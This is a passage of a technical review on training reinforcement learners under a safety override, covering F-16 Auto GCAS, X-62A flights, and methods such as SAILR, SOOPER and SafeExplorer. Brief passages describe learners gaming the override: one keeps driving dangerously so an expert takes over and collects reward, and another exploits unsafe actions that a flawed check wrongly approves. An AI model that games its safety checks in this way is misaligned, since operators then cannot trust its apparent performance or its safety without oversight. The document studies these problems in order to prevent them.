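Planned recovery needed 76% fewer overrides overall. Banerjee and colleagues also report 29% higher rewards, but the rewards they list for the 13 tasks add up to 41% more with planned recovery than with the plain method. The 29% is how much lower the plain method's total is. More than half of the gain in reward comes from two tasks with stationary obstacles, where both methods averaged close to zero overrides per episode. Only about a quarter comes from the tasks with rotating walls.

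The planner averaged 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code. At 4 m/s, the platform robot would travel 1.6 m in that time, most of its 2 m margin. A real robot would need a much faster planner, or would have to let the plain trusted policy brake while the search ran.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* allowed a dive as long as the trusted policy could pull out in time. The closest counterpart in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It overrides a human pilot rather than a learning agent, and it does not learn, but its designers also had to decide when it should take control and when it should return it.

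Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite navigation and motion sensors locate the aircraft on the map, and the software reduces the ground ahead to a profile of its highest points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. The autopilot takes over as soon as that path touches the terrain profile, as Fabara (2012) explains in *Keeping the warfighter safe*. It rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times normal gravity) until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

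This is a forward simulation of the trusted policy, much like Bastani's. Because the pilot's next action is unknown, the system tests the present state instead of a proposed action. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of 1998 test flights of an earlier version, describes a detailed model of the aircraft that tracked fuel burn and the weight and drag of weapons, and allowed for the system's processing delays.

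Earlier designs triggered at a fixed altitude, which can be too low for a fast, steep dive. Auto GCAS has no fixed trigger height. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness in 2020 and were saved by recoveries that began at about 2,600 ft and 4,000 ft above the ground.

To decide how late the system could act, the developers had pilots dive at the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team therefore designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the autopilot. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up already, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate flying. A learner has no such limit and may keep proposing to dive until the check stops it, so designers have to decide how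 close an approach is worth exploring.

The emphasis on acting late came from experience. The F-16 had carried six manual warning systems, which often went off too early. Pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the design rules for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, which makes sense because pilots can disable the system. A learner should not be able to disable the override, so its designers can put safety ahead of convenience.

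The earlier version announced "You got it!" and returned control once the flight path pointed above the threatening terrain. This condition differed from the one for taking control, but it did not always prevent a second override. On one flight over a peak, another peak came into view about a second later and triggered a further, very slight pull-up.

The 1998 tests also showed why two controllers should not steer at once. At first, the team let the pilot overrule the autopilot completely, but a wrong movement lasting 0.3 s could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. They then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but still let the pilot pull up harder. Pulling harder can help. The first pilot the system saved in service pulled 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 ft higher than the autopilot would have. For a learner, the safer rule is to ignore its commands until the trusted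 policy hands back control.

Shapiro reports that the final development tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 under the test conditions. The latest official count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

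Whether an incident counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three incidents with F-22s, which use a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, considered only one definite. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up himself, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*. A count of saves also leaves out aircraft that crashed despite having the system, so a catch rate can't be calculated from it alone.

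### A crash with the system on board

On 6 May 2023, an F-16C equipped with Auto GCAS crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the accident to a partial loss of electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, in thick cloud. The power loss invalidated the navigation unit's data, and Auto GCAS failed as a result. The pilot could not start an automatic recovery manually either, because that function depended on Auto GCAS.

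The main horizon display kept moving but showed the wrong attitude, with no failure warning. The standby display disagreed with it, and the pilot could no longer tell which way was up. He ejected 710 ft above the ground, less than three minutes after take-off, and survived with minor injuries.

The investigators found no sign of trouble in the engine, hydraulics or control surfaces. As far as they could tell, the aircraft could still physically roll upright and pull up. But without reliable data on the aircraft's position and attitude, the system could neither predict a collision nor fly the recovery. The board attributed the crash to the power loss and the weather, but could not determine why the power had failed.

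The director of the 1998 tests had suggested a second source of navigation data as a possible improvement, which is relevant to this accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that another F-16 was lost in December 2023 after its navigation unit and the backup both failed. A second source therefore helps only if it does not fail along with the first, whether from a shared fault or by chance.

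When Auto GCAS fails, control stays with the pilot, who can usually fly the aircraft without it. A learner can't be trusted to act safely without the check, so if the check malfunctions, the system must reject the learner's action and give control to the trusted policy. If the check malfunctioned because it lost data, a trusted policy that relies on the same data will fail too. The trusted policy therefore needs at least one way to reach the resting set using its own sensors and power.

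### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 in which the policy being overridden is a machine-learned agent. In 2023, its agents flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

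The X-62A's safety system monitors more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The controller does not reconnect automatically, which prevents rapid switching but interrupts the test. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the engineers left them unchanged when they installed the learned agents.

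Safety pilots can also disconnect the agent themselves. Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights, but doesn't say how many automatic trips there were. That number would show how often the agents came close to a limit.

The agents did their trial and error in simulation, as Army Recognition reports of a missile-evasion agent whose flights Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026. More recent flights also tested agents that were ready to do a job. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a crewed jet in a series that ended in April 2026. AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes an agent flying another modified F-16 in July, again with a pilot on board.

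These flights are evidence that fixed limits and a human pilot can contain a learned controller, but they did not test exploration. An already trained agent is unlikely to try strange manoeuvres, while one learning from scratch would reach the limits far more often and less predictably.

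## Training the learner while it is being overridden

An override keeps the robot safe, but the robot then carries out a different action from the one the learner proposed, so designers have to decide what the training algorithm should record. Their choice affects whether the learner can ever work without the trusted policy.

### What to record

Most learners store each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the platform robot is 6 m from the edge and moving at 4 m/s. The learner proposes holding that speed, but the trusted policy brakes, and a second later the robot is 3 m from the edge at 2 m/s. Designers can record this step in several ways.

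| Method | What the learner stores | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | Holding speed led to 3 m and 2 m/s | Holding speed here is safe |
| As proposed, with a penalty | The same, with a lower reward | Proposals that trigger an override are costly |
| As executed | Braking led to 3 m and 2 m/s | What braking does, but not what holding speed would have done |
| Left out | Nothing | Nothing directly about this step |
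| End of episode | Holding speed ended the episode | A rejected proposal forfeits all later reward |

Recording the action the learner proposed misdescribes the platform alone but correctly describes the platform and the override together. Holding speed here leads to a safe stop while the override works, but a robot that learned to do so would drive over the edge without it. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) records steps this way.

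Recording the step as executed is accurate whether or not the trusted policy overrode the learner. This works for *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. *On-policy* algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the learner chose every action. In their basic form, they divide the update for an action by the probability the learner gave it, so an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets an update 500 times larger than one with a probability of 1 in 2. This normally balances out, because the learner rarely picks the unlikely action. But if the trusted policy takes that action at every override, each override produces a large update, and these updates distort the training.

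*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes another option, which stores one record with the action the robot carried out and another with the model's prediction for the action the learner proposed. The learner would then find out, without trying it, that holding speed leaves the robot 2 m away at 4 m/s, too close to stop. A recovery check that simulates the proposed action has already made this prediction. The paper leaves this option for future work, and it currently works only with off-policy algorithms.

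### Leaving overridden steps out of the gradient

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows when an on-policy learner can leave out the steps it did not control without biasing its training. In the paper's setting, the learner acts in a fixed set of states M, and the trusted policy acts everywhere else.

Let τ be one complete run, with states s₁, s₂ and so on, executed actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and total reward r(τ). Let θ stand for the learner's adjustable parameters, π for its policy and μ for the trusted policy. The probability of the run is the product of

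- the probability of the starting state,
- π(aₜ | sₜ) for every step on which the learner acted,
- μ(aₜ | sₜ) for every step on which the trusted policy acted, and
- the probability of each next state, given the state and action before it.

Training should change θ in the direction that raises the average reward, J = Σ p(τ) r(τ). That direction is the *gradient*, ∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) r(τ). Since ∇p = p ∇log p, this equals the average over runs of ∇log p(τ) × r(τ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing θ affects only the terms for steps on which the learner acted. All the other terms drop out, leaving

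∇J = average over runs of [sum of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) over steps with sₜ in M] × r(τ).

This is the *masked policy gradient*. The reward r(τ) still covers the steps when the trusted policy was in control, so the learner gets the credit or blame for leading the robot into those situations.

A deterministic trusted policy, such as a fixed braking rule, always takes the same action in a given state. It has no probability density over continuous actions, so log μ is undefined. The result still holds, because μ does not depend on θ and can be treated as part of the environment before taking the gradient. *Importance sampling*, the usual correction for data from another policy, multiplies each step by π/μ, so it fails when the trusted policy is deterministic. Daneshmand and colleagues show that even with a random trusted policy, this step-by-step correction generally gives a biased estimate of the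 gradient.

Their proof covers the masked gradient itself, but in practice they use it inside PPO, which adds its own approximations. They also divide by the number of steps the learner controlled. Because this number varies from batch to batch, dividing by it causes a small bias that shrinks as batches get larger.

The proof also requires a takeover rule that depends only on the state, whereas recovery checks like Bastani's depend on the proposed action too. With such a check, leaving overridden steps out of the gradient can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose that in some state the learner proposes to hold its speed with probability p, and the check always replaces this with braking, which leads to a total reward of 3. Otherwise the learner proposes to slow down gently, which passes the check and leads to a total reward of 2. The average reward is 3p + 2(1 − p), so its gradient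 with respect to p is 1 and training should raise p. Without the overridden steps, the only remaining term is (1 − p) × [−1/(1 − p)] × 2 = −2, so training lowers p.

Recording the learner's proposed action at the first overridden step gives the correct gradient of 1. Masking the remaining steps of a recovery is still correct if the trusted policy keeps control regardless of what the learner proposes. However, the gradient in this example trains the learner to trigger the override, because J measures how well the two policies perform together.

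Daneshmand and colleagues also bound how far J can differ from the reward the learner would earn alone. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, γ is the discount factor and β is the discounted share of time that the learner alone would spend outside M, the difference is at most 2 r_max β/(1 − γ)². With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any policy's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100. The bound is 20 when β is 0.1%, but at 1% it is 200, which is the largest difference possible between any two policies. Designers cannot measure β during training, because the learner never runs alone.

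The masked gradient also does not train the learner to act outside M, because it omits every step there. SafeExplorer therefore adds a term that trains the learner to imitate the trusted policy's successful recoveries.

### SAILR: treating an override as the end

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, aim to train a learner that can later run without the override. Their method, SAILR, estimates the probability of eventual failure if the learner takes action a in state s and the trusted policy acts from then on. Call this Q(s, a), and let Q(s, μ) be the same probability if the trusted policy acts immediately. The difference,

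A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ),

is the *advantage*, which here means the extra risk from letting the learner act. SAILR overrides when A(s, a) is above a threshold η.

Suppose the platform robot is sliding on ice and has a 60% chance of going over the edge if it brakes now, or 61% if it holds its speed before braking. A rule that overrides whenever the risk is above 20% would reject both actions. SAILR with η = 0.02 lets the learner hold its speed, because doing so adds only 0.01 to the risk. Wagener and colleagues argue that rules based on total risk, including the one in Recovery RL, can be too conservative in such states.

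When SAILR overrides the learner, the trusted policy takes the robot to safety, but the learner's training data end at the override. The learner's proposed action is recorded as leading to a final state with a reward of −1. All other rewards are between 0 and 1, so an override is worse than any ordinary step, and the learner also loses any reward it could have received later. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records.

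This works only if every state in which some actions trigger an override also has at least one action that does not. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of overrides *partial*. With partial overrides, the best policy for the modified training problem never triggers an override. If every action in some state triggers one, the learner may still go there, because the reward it collects on the way can outweigh the penalty. The advantage rule always leaves a permitted action if the learner can take the trusted policy's actions, since the action with the lowest estimated risk has an advantage of zero or less. It may leave none if the trusted policy uses something the learner cannot, such as an external kill switch.

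The safety guarantee covers both training and later use without overrides. During training, the discounted probability of failure is at most

estimated risk of the trusted policy at the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

where σ is the most by which Q can understate the risk from one step to the next. Without the override, the bound rises by ε, which is how far the learner's total reward in the modified problem falls short of the best possible. The trusted policy has to be safe only from the starting states, not everywhere. The proof also assumes that failure is permanent and earns no further reward.

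These conditions are hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, limiting the second term to 1% requires σ + η to be no more than 0.0001. If the learner is to add no more than another 1% once the override is gone, its total reward must be within 0.01 of the best possible, when totals can be as high as 100. Neural network learners usually have no guarantee of getting that close.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay within a region smaller than the circle, and the trusted policy slowed it to a stop. SAILR was safer than the competing methods during and after training, and it earned more reward. In the second, a simulated half-cheetah running robot had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR broke this limit orders of magnitude less often during training than the competing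 methods. After training, it earned about as much reward as one of them, constrained policy optimization (CPO).

A learner that has no violations in training may still be unsafe without the override. One version of SAILR for the half-cheetah replaced the multi-step risk estimate with a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. The learner had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the override was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. The versions that planned several steps ahead produced learners that were consistently safe on their own.

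### SOOPER: comparing the learner with the trusted policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues separate learning about the environment from training the learner. Their method, SOOPER, uses every real step, recorded as executed, to improve a set of environment models. It then trains the learner in simulated runs based on those models, where unsafe actions do no harm.

On the real system, SOOPER's budget rule lets the learner take action a at time t only if

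c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where c is the discounted cost so far in the episode, Q is the cautious estimate of the cost still to come under the trusted policy, and d is the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. If the models predict a further cost of 3 and their uncertainty adds 4, the total is 11 and the trusted policy takes over. After more data reduce the addition to 1, the total is 8 and the learner may try the action.

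In the simulated runs, an action that would trigger an override ends the episode, as in SAILR. But instead of −1, the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the trusted policy would earn from that point. If this estimate is 30, the learner gains by keeping control only if its own expected reward is more than 30. It also gets a bonus for trying actions for which the models' predictions are uncertain, so it collects the data that make later overrides less likely.

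Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove the limit on expected cost and also that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best policy that keeps within the budget, tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. They criticise SAILR because its comparable guarantee depends on overrides becoming rare, with no formal conditions that ensure this happens.

But SOOPER needs a stronger trusted policy than SAILR does. The policy must stay within the budget under every model plausible at the start, and its future cost from every state must be no higher than the best policy's. The proofs also assume normally distributed disturbances and known limits on how sharply the system, reward and cost can change. In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks, which may not meet these conditions.

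Wendl and colleagues trained trusted policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then ran SOOPER on the correct physics in five simulated tasks. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and on each task it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit, including SAILR. It also stayed within the limit when it had to swing up a pole using only camera images, and when the trusted policy was trained entirely on recorded data.

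In a hardware test of SOOPER, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its controls and the motion-tracking system. The trusted policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs with different random seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the trusted policy's reward and kept the measured cost within its limit. This is good evidence that a learner can improve on its trusted policy while training on a real machine. However, the limit applies only to expected cost, and the car was reset after every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave training without resets as an open problem.

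### When overrides cost nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overrides need not leave the learner with a worse policy in the long run, even though they stop it from trying some actions. The result requires a *perfect* filter, which overrides an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest controlled-invariant set, and always replaces it with one that could not. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, which amounts to recording the learner's proposed action at every step, even when the filter overrides it.

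The highest reward the learner can achieve under the filter equals that of the best policy that never leaves the safe set. That safe policy proposes only actions the filter allows, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The learner cannot do better, because the filter turns any policy it follows into a safe one. If the learner comes within ε of this maximum during training, it will also be within ε in use, provided the same filter stays on.

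The theorem gives no rate of learning. It assumes that the system starts in the safe set and that its behaviour, rewards and filter do not change over time. It also requires a set of states from which failure can be avoided with certainty, which may not exist if disturbances have no upper limit. With the normally distributed disturbances that Wendl and colleagues assume, any state might lead to failure with some tiny probability.

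Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. The car had more than 40 sensor readings, too many to compute a perfect filter, so they trained a neural network as the trusted policy and tried two recovery checks. The first was a forward simulation like Bastani's, with a standstill as the resting set, and it had no violations in five training runs on each task. The second used a learned safety value and had some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at the first violation.

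With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one. On the circle task, the learner with the simulated check improved much faster than the others and ended with a higher reward. The fastest driving on this task brings the car close to the wall, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from wasting time on crashes. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show that an approximate filter can be permissive enough, at least for a car that can always stop.

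A weak trusted policy violates the theorem's main condition. Suppose the platform robot has to travel 12 m from a standstill to a shelf at the edge and stop there. It can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². The fastest safe trip takes 4.9 s, with the robot speeding up to 4.9 m/s over the first half of the distance and braking over the second. With the gentle trusted policy from the earlier example, which brakes at only 1 m/s², and a check that runs continuously, the robot can speed up for only 4 m, reaching 4 m/s, and must brake over the remaining 8 m, so the trip takes 6 s.

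More training cannot regain the lost 1.1 s, even though the learner could brake hard enough itself. The loss comes from the trusted policy's limited ability to recover, not its slowness at deliveries. A perfect filter could use a trusted policy that was very bad at the task, because the best safe policy would never trigger an override. This is consistent with Wagener and colleagues' bound on lost reward, which is 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger an override, plus the learner's own shortfall ε. With a perfect filter, the first term is zero. With the gently braking robot, the best policy would trigger an override on every trip, so the bound allows a large loss.

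*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that an override can improve performance. Its learner controls a system and decides how long to wait before the next command, with longer waits preferred. Removing the override and the penalty for triggering it cut the average wait from 0.39 to 0.27 s on a simulated pendulum and from 0.31 to 0.17 s on a cart-pole. Part of the gain may come from better training, but the override also protects the system in use, and the learner can come to depend on that protection.

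### Learners that rely on the override

If the trusted policy is good at the task and its rewards count towards the learner's total, the learner can increase that total by being overridden. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) warns that a learner supervised by an expert driver may keep driving dangerously so that the expert takes over. The learner then earns a high reward during training but cannot drive by itself. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever proposals are followed by reward.

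Their remedy is to limit overrides to an average of C per episode. Training maximises

total reward − λ × (number of overrides − C),

and raises the price λ while overrides are above the limit. Simple ways of adjusting λ made training unstable, so they adjust it with a standard feedback controller that also responds to past errors and to the current trend.

Peng and colleagues also use the expert's actions as demonstrations. In states where the expert took over, training raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the actions the learner would choose. They trained the learner on 100 scenes in a driving simulator and tested it on 50 others, and report that it drove more safely than competing methods in both sets. However, their system overrides any action that the expert would be unlikely to take. This suits a learner that should drive like the expert, but it blocks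 safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

Hamilton and colleagues measured how much learners depend on the override. They trained 880 learners to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using several kinds of override and several ways of recording it, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then tested each learner 100 times with the override and 100 times without it. The table shows the average success rates for learners trained with PPO and a check that simulates the trusted policy's recovery.

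| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the two-dimensional docking task, the learner depended strongly on the override, and the penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it. The penalty was only 0.001 for each overridden step. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a learner overridden on every step lost at most 1 point, the same amount it gained by docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties.

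The averages also hide differences between learners. With the same task and training method, the random seed alone determined whether a learner became dependent on the override. Dependence was more common with PPO than with the off-policy algorithm tested. Recording the step as executed did not reliably prevent dependence. In the two-dimensional docking task, learners trained that way also did worse without the override.

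The type of override mattered too. The learners that did best alone had trained with a trusted policy that took over completely, but only when the learner reached the boundary of a safe region calculated in advance. Learners trained with the smallest possible corrections succeeded earlier but needed more data to reach a high reward. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to late overrides letting the learner explore a wider range of situations.

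Across all the experiments, the most consistent method was to train with no override and penalise actual violations. This is possible in a simulator but not on a machine where a single violation is irreversible. If the learner has to stay safe while training, the paper recommends an override with a penalty.

### Removing the override after training

Designers may want to remove the override after training because it needs resources available only during training, such as a computer fast enough to plan many steps ahead. Of the methods here, SAILR offers the clearest theoretical support for removing it, under strict conditions. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies only while the filter stays on. SOOPER's learner also needs the override in use, because it may deliberately hand control to the trusted policy wherever that policy would earn more reward. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise treat their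 trusted policy as a permanent fallback.

Keeping the override is therefore the sensible default. If it must be removed after training, designers should penalise overrides or treat them as the end of the episode during training, and then test whether the finished learner depends on them. Switching the override off for this test is fine in a simulator, but on a real machine it would expose the system to the failures the override is meant to prevent.

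Designers can run a safer test with the override still on. Once training has stopped, the learner behaves as it would alone until the first override. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent episodes with no overrides and no failures. By the rule of three, this supports the claim that, without the override, fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes under the same conditions would include a failure or an action the override would have rejected. If overrides still occur, some may have been unnecessary, but designers cannot assume the learner would have recovered by itself.

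## When the trusted policy is itself imperfect

A trusted policy can be flawed in five ways, and each needs a different repair. After a failure, engineers first have to identify the fault from the logs.

| Fault | Example on the platform | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy sometimes fails | The brakes slip once in 100 stops | A few recoveries fail from states where most succeed |
| The check misjudges what the policy can recover from | The check assumes dry-floor braking on a wet floor | The robot keeps stopping farther on than predicted |
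| The policy takes over in a state it has never met | The robot is sliding sideways at the handover | Failures start from states unlike any in the tests |
| The resting set is unsafe | The robot stops on a slope and later rolls off | A failure follows a recovery that looked complete |
| The policy is too cautious | The robot brakes at 1 m/s² when it could brake at 2 m/s² | Few failures, many overrides, and a learner that visits few new states |

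The log must therefore record the state at each handover, the action the learner proposed, the path the model predicted and the path the robot took. It must also continue after the robot reaches the resting set, or the roll down the slope will look like an unrelated accident.

Replaying a failed recovery many times in a simulator separates the first two faults. If the trusted policy succeeds in 99 replays out of 100, it was unlucky. If it fails every time, the check should never have relied on it in that situation. A misjudgement can also show up before any harm occurs. For example, on a wet floor the robot overshoots its predicted stopping point in every recovery, including those that end safely. Replaying rejected actions shows whether the system is too cautious. If the trusted policy could have recovered from most of them, most of the overrides were unnecessary.

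### Two routes to failure

Suppose a learner proposes 100,000 actions, of which 2,000 are unrecoverable. A check that misses 5% of those lets 100 through. It overrides the other 1,900, and if the trusted policy fails in 1% of these overrides, 19 more end in failure. The total is 119. In general, with U unrecoverable proposals, a miss rate m and a failure rate f in overrides, the number of failures is

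U × [m + (1 − m) × f].

This slightly overstates the harm, because the learner may sometimes save itself where the trusted policy could not.

The 99% catch rate in this example reflects only the 19 failures that followed an override, and omits the 100 that triggered none. A perfect trusted policy would still leave those 100 failures, whereas halving the check's miss rate would reduce the total to about 70. If the check missed only 0.5%, most failures would instead follow overrides, with about 20 from overrides and 10 from misses. Engineers need to count both kinds of failure before deciding whether to improve the check or the trusted policy.

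### Why the miss rate can rise during training

The 5% is an average over the actions the learner proposes now, and training changes what it proposes. If every override reduces the learner's reward, it soon stops proposing most of the 1,900 actions that the check catches. It has no such reason to stop proposing the 100 that the check misses. If the caught proposals fall to 190 and the missed ones stay at 100, the same check has a miss rate of 34%.

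So far, misses cause no more failures than before. But some of the wrongly approved actions may earn extra reward. For example, the check might not account for a patch of oil on the quickest route to the shelf. Training then makes these proposals more common. If they rise to 300, the miss rate reaches 61% and three times as many unrecoverable actions get through. The learner eventually learns to avoid the oil, but only after experiencing failures. It learns slowly if the robot crosses safely most of the time, or if the crash comes long after the action that caused it.

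A learner can also keep proposing a bad action after the check has improved. Suppose an early version of the check approves a dangerous shortcut, and the learner learns a high value estimate for the shortcut. A later version rejects it. If the learner records only the actions the robot carries out, it gets no new data about the shortcut, so the estimate stays high.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) warn in *RECREG* that learners can get stuck proposing rewarding but unsafe actions in this way. To fix this, they set an action's estimated value to zero whenever the check rejects it. This works because they assume rewards are never negative, so no action can be worth less than zero. This change corrects the learner's estimates for actions the check now rejects, but not for those it still wrongly approves.

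### SafeExplorer on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues measured the effects of an unreliable trusted policy when they tested SafeExplorer, which uses the masked gradient described earlier. They trained three simulated robots to move without falling over. HalfCheetah runs in two dimensions, so it can't fall sideways. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The third is a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints.

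Each robot had its own trusted policy, a neural network trained to stand the robot up and steady it from random poses. The trusted policy took over when the robot's height and tilt differed too much from an upright stance, and handed back control once they were close enough again. The permitted difference started small and grew throughout training.

The comparison included five other methods. One was ordinary PPO, with no trusted policy. Two used the same trusted policy and trigger as SafeExplorer but recorded overridden steps differently. The first recorded the learner's proposed action, as Recovery RL does. The second also subtracted a penalty, as in Safe Legged, a method for legged robots. The last two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, had no trusted policy and were trained with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

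| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL's recording rule | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Safe Legged's recording rule | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on Go1. SafeExplorer also earned the highest reward on Ant and Go1. On HalfCheetah, its reward of 3,855 was about the same as that of the best other method.

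SafeExplorer's lead over the two constrained methods is less consistent. CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, though it earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward on Ant. On Go1, CPO fell more often than PPO and ended up with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit.

Daneshmand and colleagues also defined success on each robot as reaching a set reward level. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached that level with all ten seeds, and the five other methods never did. In a typical SafeExplorer run, the robot had fallen only 24 times by then. Most of its falls came later, while the trigger distance was still growing.

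On HalfCheetah, the success level was too high to be informative. SafeExplorer reached it with three seeds and the Safe Legged version with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The weak trusted policy on Ant

The trusted policy for Ant was much less reliable than the other two. To measure the catch rates, Daneshmand and colleagues logged every state where the trusted policy took over during a training run, then replayed the recovery from each one. They did this for SafeExplorer and for a version that did not imitate recoveries.

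| Robot | Catch rate, SafeExplorer | Catch rate, no imitation | Takeovers, SafeExplorer | Takeovers, no imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.8% | 100.0% | 80,546 | 338,671 |
| Ant | 91.3% | 70.4% | 16,366 | 35,150 |
| Go1 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 94,212 | 255,881 |

The two Ant runs used the same trusted policy, so the gap between 91% and 70% must come from the states in which the learners handed over control. A catch rate therefore depends on the learner as well as the trusted policy. Given the number of takeovers, these rates amount to about 1,400 failed recoveries with SafeExplorer and 10,400 without imitation. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap might differ with other seeds.

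Daneshmand and colleagues think Ant's trusted policy was weak because its training penalised strong motor commands, which a robot needs to steady itself in three dimensions. They have not confirmed this by training a version without the penalty. They kept the weak policy on purpose, since real recovery controllers will also have limits.

It caused a feedback cycle in the two methods with different recording rules. The learner entered an unsafe state, the trusted policy took over and often failed, and the learner learned nothing about how to avoid such states by itself, so it soon entered another. Both methods ended with more falls than PPO, which had no trusted policy. Halving the trigger distance reduced the Recovery RL version's falls to 15,628, but its reward was still only 103. These results are weak evidence about the original Recovery RL, which uses a different learning algorithm and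 a learned risk estimate in place of this trigger.

The version of SafeExplorer without imitation also got stuck on Ant. The robot learned to balance briefly, but the trusted policy stayed in control for nearly all of training. This appears in the logs as an override rate that never falls.

### Imitating only successful recoveries

SafeExplorer breaks the cycle with an imitation term that uses only successful recoveries, those in which the robot got back within the permitted distance. For each action in a successful recovery, the term slightly raises the probability that the learner would choose the same action in the same state. On Ant, this increased the final reward from 174 to 2,698 and cut falls from 35,481 to 866.

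The learner also became able to manage without the trusted policy. In a separate test with that policy switched off, Ant learners trained with SafeExplorer averaged a reward of 3,124, compared with 299 for PPO. No other version earned more than 1,215.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from leaving out failed recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test a version that copied every recovery, which would have measured this directly. The closest version used a "soft" rule that weighted each recovery by how much it improved the robot's estimated prospects, and could push the learner away from an action after a bad outcome. On Ant, it earned a reward of 663 with 11,745 falls, which was better than no imitation but much worse than the simple rule.

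Giving imitation 1,000 times the standard weight raised the average number of falls on Ant from 423 to 7,738 in a separate set of runs.

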